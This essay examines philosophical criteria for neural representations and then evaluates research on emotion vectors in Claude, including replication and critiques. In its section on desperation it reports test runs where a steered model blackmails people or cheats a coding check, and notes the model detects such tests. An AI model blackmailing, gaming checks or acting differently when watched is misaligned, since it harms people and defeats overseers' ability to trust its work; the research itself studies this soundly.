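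Smoke can't be wrong about a fire. If a theatre's smoke machine leads a passer-by to call the fire brigade, only the passer-by has made a mistake. A smoke alarm that goes off in the same theatre has given a false alarm, because its function is to warn of fire and there is none. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may be false. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a row of dominoes, in which each fall reliably indicates the one before, but calling it a representation of that fall explains nothing further.

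Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Baker and colleagues accept that this is useful for some purposes, but point out that it would also make a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement, and that it provides no way to identify a misrepresentation.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

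- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Her example is a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check for information, the researcher trains a probe to read each word's part of speech from the activations. The other two criteria require edits to the activation, and the probe's reading shows what each edit has done. With invented readings, the tests could look like this:

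| Test | Sentence | Probe's reading of "waltzes" | Expected effect on BERT's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | She waltzes across the room | From 90% verb to 50% | Worse |
| Misrepresentation | John danced waltzes across the room | From 90% verb to 10% | Better |
| Extra control | She waltzes across the room | From 90% verb to 10% | Worse |

The edit that tests for use removes information, raising the entropy of the probe's reading from 0.47 bits to its maximum of 1 bit. The edit that tests for misrepresentation leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits but replaces a wrong reading with the right one. The control in the last row, which is not Harding's, would detect an edit that makes every sentence look grammatical.

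Harding also requires that the edits leave other properties roughly unchanged, and that they work according to every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation. Researchers can only approximate this standard, so she treats representation as a matter of degree. She also warns against assuming that an interchange can replace the correction. Copying the state from another sentence works only if the model represented that sentence correctly, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

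### Does a representation have to be able to go wrong?

Yetman keeps versions of the information and use criteria but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to help explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to help explain its failures, and Yetman objects that neither does so alone. For example, someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if the compass points the wrong way, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine if they stay on them.

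These examples weaken Harding's test. Correcting the side streets on the second map would not help a driver who never leaves the highway, so a correction can fail to improve the output even when the original state was inaccurate. But the examples don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, because Yetman's point depends on the second map being wrong about the side streets.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also give a positive reason to keep the criterion. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that a system's use of information is not enough for representation, because use alone doesn't explain how a state could be true or false. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. For BERT, a wrong judgement on the task that shaped the state might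 be such a failure.

### Fear, danger, or either?

A state can be wrong only if it means one thing rather than another. Suppose a state fires for frightened people and also for vivid descriptions of danger in which nobody is afraid, such as a guidebook's account of avalanches. The state is wrong about the guidebook if it means "fear", but right if it means "danger" or "fear or danger".

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a brain state that dogs trigger and that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers too. The response to the horse seems to be an error, but the state could also mean "dog, or horse in poor light", and then there would be no error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of ruling out this second meaning the disjunction problem.

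Collecting more texts that activate a state won't settle whether it represents fear and is sometimes wrong, or represents "fear or danger". If the state is active on 100 texts, 80 with fear and 20 with danger alone, the label "fear" fits 80 of them and "fear or danger" fits all 100. A researcher who always picks the label that fits best will therefore keep joining concepts with "or" and never conclude that a state misrepresented a text.

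Some theories try to determine what a state means from the information it carries. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Fred Dretske's strict definition, under which a state carries the information that there is fear only if fear is certain given the state. If the probability of fear given the state is 0.8, and there is danger in the remaining cases, the state carries only the information that there is fear or danger. Looser definitions require only that the state make fear more likely, but by that standard it also carries information about danger, burglary and anything else that often accompanies fear.

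Dretske ties a state's meaning to the information it carried at the end of the learning period, which makes later errors possible. On this view, the state's response to the guidebook would be an error only if the state did not yet respond to such texts when learning ended.

Fodor answers that the wrong causes depend on the right one. A painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Researchers could try something similar on a network by training away the state's response to fear and checking whether its response to danger disappears too, then doing the reverse on a fresh copy. If removing the response to fear also removes the response to danger, but not the other way round, the state means fear on his account. If the same weights produce both responses, both may disappear each time, which would make the test inconclusive.

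**History.** Ruth Millikan and others hold that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, and that its function comes from the history that explains why the state exists. If our state persisted because it helped the model deal with frightened people, it means fear, and its response to the guidebook is a false alarm. It could still mean fear even if such false alarms were frequent. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a needless escape does much less harm than a missed predator.

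However, a state's history can be consistent with more than one meaning. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Karen Neander thinks the states represent small, dark, moving objects, but "fly" or "food" would also fit this history, because the three usually occurred together.

Another objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman would behave like the original, but its states would have no history to give them a function. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the weights of a trained language model. The resulting model would give the same answers as the trained one, but on a strictly historical theory its states would mean nothing.

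Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled meaning at first. He argues that they acquire one as Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On his view, function can come from learning or design as well as from evolution.

Landau and Keren emphasise that a state's function also depends on the parts of the system that read it. A researcher could strengthen the state and see how the model's replies change. If the model offers reassurance, the later layers use the state as a sign of fear. If it gives evacuation routes, they use it as a sign of danger. If a high reading on the guidebook made the model comfort a reader who wasn't upset, the state would have produced a response suited to fear when there was none.

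Defining a state's meaning by how the network uses it is the most practical of the answers, because researchers can intervene on a network today but can't easily recover its training history. But this may not give the state a single meaning, since some layers could use it for reassurance and others for safety advice. Baker and colleagues cite a part of the frog's brain that responds to moving dark spots and drives the capture of prey. Scientists have known this for decades and still debate what activity in that part represents.

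### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can supply the history that Millikan's theory requires. Weights that reduce prediction error persist, much as traits that help an animal survive do. Training adjusts weights directly towards lower error, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both training and evolution make it possible to distinguish success from failure.

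Initial training rewards only the prediction of text, which makes it less clear that a model's internal states represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could improve the model's predictions. For example, a model that keeps track of which character is afraid should be better at predicting "her hands shook". That is plausible, but training strengthens whatever lowers the error, and where fear and danger always occur together, a state that tracks either would do about equally well. Only texts that separate the two, such as a story about a calm climber or a child afraid of the dark in a safe house, could lead training to favour one over the other.

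Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training, in which people rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness, is a better source of function. A false answer then fails by the standard that shaped the model. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the function could be to match the facts or to match the raters' opinions. This is another version of the disjunction problem.

### Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

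In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown symbol would lead only to more unknown symbols. Neural networks face the same difficulty, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem. A model trained on text relates vectors to other vectors, so it isn't clear how any of them could be about something in the world, such as a coconut.

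In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so any message it sends about coconuts seems to get its meaning entirely from the person who reads it.

Giving the model images may not be enough to connect its internal states to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would connect the word "coconut" to sights and movements, but it would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording. They argue that the network needs a connection to coconuts themselves, and that text can provide one indirectly because people wrote it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched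 uranium, yet they can refer to it because of what others have told them. Given such a connection, the functions that internal states acquire in training make it possible for those states to misrepresent the world.

One weakness in the comparison with people is that someone who reads about uranium has already handled metal and been ill, while a text-only model has no comparable experience. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that reference doesn't always require direct contact. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both. They leave open whether the octopus can represent a catapult it has only read about, because that depends on what happens inside it.

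A matching structure isn't enough to establish reference. In an experiment Yetman describes, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name the colours for new codes. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they systematically reassigned the codes but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. GPT-3 had evidently learned something about how colours relate to one another, but the same relations fit either assignment, so they can't determine which state refers to red. Landau and Keren similarly argue that when different models' activations have the same structure, this agreement doesn't establish what any of the states are about.

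### More than a decodable map

The definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoids most of this philosophy. It starts from a world $w$, such as a customer with an opinion, which an observation process $\alpha$ turns into an input, such as a written review. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the review into an activation. The activation contains a model of the world if a simple readout $g$ recovers a simple description $\varphi$ of it:

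$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

The definition so far describes only a decodable map, and it adds three conditions. The model must be learned, meaning an equally simple readout of the raw input would fail. It must be emergent, meaning no equally simple function could read it from the network's output. It must also be causal, meaning that changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way.

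Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. This is more interesting than finding sentiment inside a sentiment classifier, because the network wasn't trained to rate reviews. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

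The condition that a world model be learned is easy to overlook. Other researchers have decoded the locations of places from language models, but word co-occurrence counts already reveal a lot about location, so Li and colleagues want more work done before calling this a learned world model. They also suspect that general-purpose networks have at most local world models, which hold only for some kinds of input.

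The definition doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher chooses $\varphi$. If every positive review came with five stars, "the customer is pleased" and "the customer gave five stars" would satisfy the equation equally well.

### When is a representation a belief?

A model can represent a character's fear while writing a story without believing that anyone is afraid. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who had earlier found that truth probes failed on negated sentences, proposed four standards for calling a state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Yetman explains that such a state has to carry information about truth.

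Roughly, accuracy means the state is usually right about things the model can be expected to have learned. Coherence rules out a state that rates both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Uniformity means the state works in the same way across subjects, from geography to Spanish vocabulary. Use means the model relies on the state when it generates text, as a person relies on a belief. Yetman thinks this last standard should be more specific about the state's causal role and the behaviour it supports.

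A belief can still be false under these standards, since accuracy doesn't require the state to be right every time. Goldstein and Levinstein add that belief requires stable dispositions to act. In 2024, they judged the evidence that language models had such dispositions inconclusive.

### Does the label belong to the interpreter?

The broadest doubt is that language models contain no representations and only look up memorised patterns. Yetman's best evidence against this comes from a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training data, but 99.98% of its moves across a full range of games were still legal. Goldstein and Levinstein add that editing the board position that a probe had found inside such a model changed its moves to match. A table of memorised games can't explain these results.

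A harder doubt to answer is that the state may be real and useful while its label comes from the researcher. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to reach the exit, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because it shows where the rat could climb out. What counts as useful information therefore depends on how the researcher describes the task. A language model's task could be described as predicting text, satisfying a user or telling the truth, and each description could lead to a different label for the same state.

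Harding allows that it could be misleading to say models represent anything, in which case only the arithmetic and the behaviour would be left to explain. She also accepts that when two properties can't be separated, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. That is different from a case where nobody has yet tried to separate them. A researcher who labels the activations "fear" and one who labels them "danger" should expect different readings for the calm climber, and they can settle at least that disagreement by running the text through the network. If no text, edit or fact about training would favour either label, nothing about the network supports preferring "fear", and the label is the researcher's choice.

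## How well do the emotion vectors found in Claude pass these tests?

The emotion vectors are a good test case because the claims about them range from how directions are built from examples to how those directions change a model's behavior. The study appeared in April 2026, and a replication in another model and a critique by two psychologists have followed.

### Building 171 vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics. The model had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and circumstances, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym.

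They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let $\mu_e$ be the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, and $\bar\mu$ the average across all the emotions. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which these varied, keeping enough to explain half the variance. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the vector for $e$ is

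$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\mu_e - \bar\mu)$$

The first factor removes the neutral directions, which count here as nuisance directions. Every emotion has the same hundred topics, so the topics should mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

Stories on the same topic can describe different events, and those differences don't cancel out. For example, one topic is a hidden letter in a used book, and in one of the "afraid" stories the letter is about a murder. The "afraid" vector could therefore represent danger as well as fear. It could also represent tight chests and shaking hands, which appear often because the stories had to be written without naming the emotion.

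### Twelve scenarios and a changing dose

The first test used twelve prompts, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it, including the break-in prompt for "afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vectors generally matched their intended scenarios. The break-in prompt doesn't mention shaking hands, so the "afraid" vector can't be only a detector of bodily symptoms. But twelve prompts is a small sample, and some contain other emotional language, such as "grateful" in the prompt for "loving". Keeman's keyword-free scenes controlled for wording more strictly.

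It is also unclear whose emotion the vectors detect at the colon. The "loving" vector was active in all twelve scenarios, even the one about an eviction notice. That fits the tone of the coming reply better than the user's feelings. On eight further prompts, where the user's emotion differed from that of a suitable reply, readings during the reply correlated more strongly with readings at the colon (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). A high "afraid" reading at the colon may therefore reflect the reply more than the user's emotion.

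In another version of the Tylenol test, a cheerful user says they have taken some of the painkiller, the pain is gone and they want help getting more. Two prompts differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is either 1000 mg or 8000 mg. The "terrified" reading shows no clear difference between them in early layers, but in later layers it is higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon. Both prompts use the same words, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the difference. It could still come from a direction that represents large numbers, so the test also needs prompts in which a larger number is good news, such as the months of savings someone has left.

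Like the calm climber in the previous section, this prompt helps separate fear from danger. The user feels great, yet the "terrified" reading rises even during the user's own message. Sofroniew and colleagues think the rise reflects the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expresses. "Danger" is therefore a better label than "terror" for this vector, unless it represents the alarm a well-informed reader would feel.

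Negation gives further evidence that the later layers respond to more than words. In early layers, the vector for an emotion is active at the emotion word whether the user says they feel the emotion or says they don't. By the late layers, its activation in the negated case has fallen almost to zero.

### Preferences among 64 activities

To test whether the vectors are related to the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from explaining science to helping with fraud. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer and compared its scores for the answers "A" and "B". They used these choices to calculate an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, for each activity. Being trusted with something important had a rating of 2465, formatting tables 1374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

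The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the correlation between activation and the ratings was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

Harmful activities account for part of this. The model rates them low, presumably because it was trained to, and their descriptions tend to activate "hostile". The correlations calculated from the researchers' table are only about 0.49 and −0.51 without the 16 activities they classed as misaligned or unsafe. Some individual readings are also odd. For example, working on something "genuinely boring" has a slightly higher "blissful" reading than being genuinely thanked, but the model rates it about half as high.

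To test whether the model uses these states to choose, the researchers also steered it by adding a vector to the words describing half of the activities and leaving the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen 77% of the time after a rise of 212 points, and 15% of the time after a fall of 303.

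Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's original association with preference and its steering effect was 0.85. Steering can't have worked by promoting emotion words, because the model answers with a letter, or by promoting one letter, because every pair of options appears in both orders. General disruption is also a poor explanation, since different vectors at the same strength moved the ratings in opposite directions. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the readings correlated with preference at nearly every layer.

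Two other explanations remain. One is that the model responds to valence in general, not to bliss or hostility in particular. An emotion's valence, as rated by a language model, correlated at 0.76 with how strongly its vector was associated with preference. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that valence explains much of the relationship.

Steering also changed what the model took the activity to be. The researchers used a strength of 0.5, which means the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. When they asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people and steered with "blissful" at strength 0.3, it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212-point rise may therefore reflect a preference for a different activity.

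Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) examined the valence problem in two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They built vectors for eight emotions, removed the space these span, and measured how much worse the models became at telling positive from negative texts. As a control, they removed random spaces, and they adjusted the emotion removal to change the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the control did in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

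The emotion space also contained 41% to 67% of a direction built directly from positive and negative texts, while random spaces contained about 1% or less. The models may therefore have performed worse because they lost information about sentiment in general, so Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism unique to emotion.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Valence is a less convincing explanation for the results on misconduct. One test was a blackmail scenario like the one in the J-lens experiments. In another, the model has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can pass by checking a few entries and assuming that the rest follow the same pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at a strength of only 0.05, a tenth of that in the preference test:

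| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, but "sad" should have increased it if unpleasantness alone were the cause. The cheating results also count against word promotion, because steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often without any clear sign of desperation in its writing.

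"Desperate" may still be too narrow a label. The vector raises the probability of the word "urgent", and it became active when the model detected during a coding session that it had used much of its token budget. A state representing urgency or lack of options could produce the same results. The blackmail figures also come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version detects the test so often that it rarely attempts blackmail.

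### The same recipe in Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their code or their stories. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) therefore had Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories to the same design. Hollowell ran them through Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that had not been trained as an assistant.

The main comparison is of how the 171 vectors are arranged. In Claude, the direction along which they differ most runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Across 45 emotions rated by humans, an emotion's position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with its valence rating. In Gemma the correlation was 0.72, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference could be sampling noise.

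The second direction corresponds to arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The correlations were almost identical, at 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma. Hollowell still does not count arousal as replicated, because the result held only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This standard is stricter than matching the original number, but it is sensible because a basic axis of emotion shouldn't depend on how many words a researcher lists.

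*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also studied how open models arrange emotions, using the distances between activations. According to Hollowell, the paper found a slight curve, in which strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal.

Much of this structure exists before the model does any processing. Hollowell averaged Gemma's fixed token vectors over the same stories, without running any layers, and got a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings but only 0.18 with arousal ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word vectors to show a similar arrangement, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check. The geometry is good evidence that related emotions have related vectors, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model works out what characters feel.

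Hollowell also searched 25 million tokens of ordinary text for the token that gave each vector its highest reading. For about 52% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". The figure for random directions was 66%, so the emotion vectors did better than chance, but not by much. Many of the numbers came from placeholders for people's names in anonymised chats. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so a vector's reading over a whole passage is more trustworthy than its highest token.

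Some vectors were also hard to tell apart at their highest readings. The top-twenty lists for sixteen fear-related vectors contained only 72 different tokens out of a possible 320. Hollowell compares the group to a single detector of racing hearts. One would expect this if the bodily symptoms in the stories had become part of the vectors, although the break-in and dose prompts show that, in Claude at least, the vectors also respond to other things.

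The twelve scenarios did not transfer. In every one, Hollowell found that the vector with the highest raw reading was for the wrong emotion, probably because some vectors read high on everything. Suppose "sad" reads 6 on every prompt, while "afraid" reads 5 on the break-in and 3 on the rest. "Sad" still has the highest reading on the break-in, even though only "afraid" has risen above its usual level. After subtracting each vector's average reading, Hollowell found the right emotion among the top 15 of 171 in all twelve scenarios. But Hollowell made this correction after the strict test had failed, and so treats the finding as a clue rather than a result. The comparison is also imperfect because the readings came from the end of the user's message instead of the colon before the reply.

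The replication supports the findings about how the vectors are arranged, especially for valence. It adds no evidence that they influence behaviour, because Hollowell didn't steer Gemma or remove anything from its activations.

### Do these states do what emotions do?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause behaviour modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that this leaves out much of what emotions do. In their account, emotions involve interpreting a situation in context and then reorganising how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these effects last long enough to shape a whole episode.

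They accept that Claude interprets situations somewhat flexibly. But they point out that brain studies have not found one consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent fear vector seems to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotional state.

The contrast with the brain is weaker than it appears, because the method would produce one vector per emotion no matter how much the individual cases varied. The "afraid" vector, for example, is an average over 1,200 stories. To learn how consistently Claude represents fear, researchers would have to compare the activations for individual stories with that average.

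Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is stronger. They argue that the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or changing its motivation. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured outputs, so their results can't show otherwise. Goldenberg and Gross also argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but this doesn't rule out these effects, because which earlier words a transformer draws on depends on its activations as well as its fixed weights. A fear vector could therefore concentrate the model's attention on threatening words, and researchers could check whether it does.

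The evidence on whether the states last mostly supports the critics. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% expected from random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

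The researchers reply that a transformer may not need a lasting state, because it can access earlier text. When a passage mentions a person again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again in later layers. This could keep behaviour consistent, but the mechanism differs from the persistent state in Goldenberg and Gross's account. The blackmail experiment can't show persistence, since the researchers kept steering throughout. A better test would be to steer the model during one message, stop, and check whether its later decisions were still affected.

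Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model had emotions if its states produced sustained changes of this kind across several parts of its processing. They do not require it to have a body or conscious feeling.

### Having the concept, using it and being afraid

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude has concepts of emotions, such as fear, and that these concepts guide its behaviour. These two claims are easy to confuse with each other and with the claim that Claude feels the emotions. The researchers say that their work does not address whether the model has subjective experience.

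There is good evidence that the fear vectors represent a concept, provided that "fear" can include danger. Researchers derived the "afraid" vector from stories, but it also responded to a user's request for help. The closely related "terrified" vector responded to a dose that the user did not realize was dangerous. If the vectors only detected emotion words or the style of the stories, that would not explain all of these responses.

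The best-known evidence that emotion concepts guide behaviour concerns desperation, calm, bliss and hostility. For fear, the most informative experiment used vectors built from dialogues, with separate ones for the speaker's emotion and the other person's. These two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. When the user wrote only "Hi, Claude" and the researchers steered with the vector for a frightened speaker, the model replied that it didn't know what to do and asked for help. When they steered with the vector for the other person being frightened, it told the user that they were safe. A vector that only made frightened words more likely would not explain this reassurance. However, the published replies are single examples and many of the other replies are garbled, so this is weaker evidence than the blackmail rates.

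None of these tests shows that Claude is afraid. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise concludes that the strongest evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Even a model that met Goldenberg and Gross's conditions might feel nothing, because those conditions concern how it processes information. Claude's own reports don't help much either, since steering with an emotion vector makes the matching word more likely after "I feel" whether or not Claude feels anything.

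The speaker vectors were also much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to use the same representation for its own character's fear as for anyone else's. If a high reading were enough to show that Claude was afraid, it would also be afraid whenever it wrote dialogue for a frightened character.
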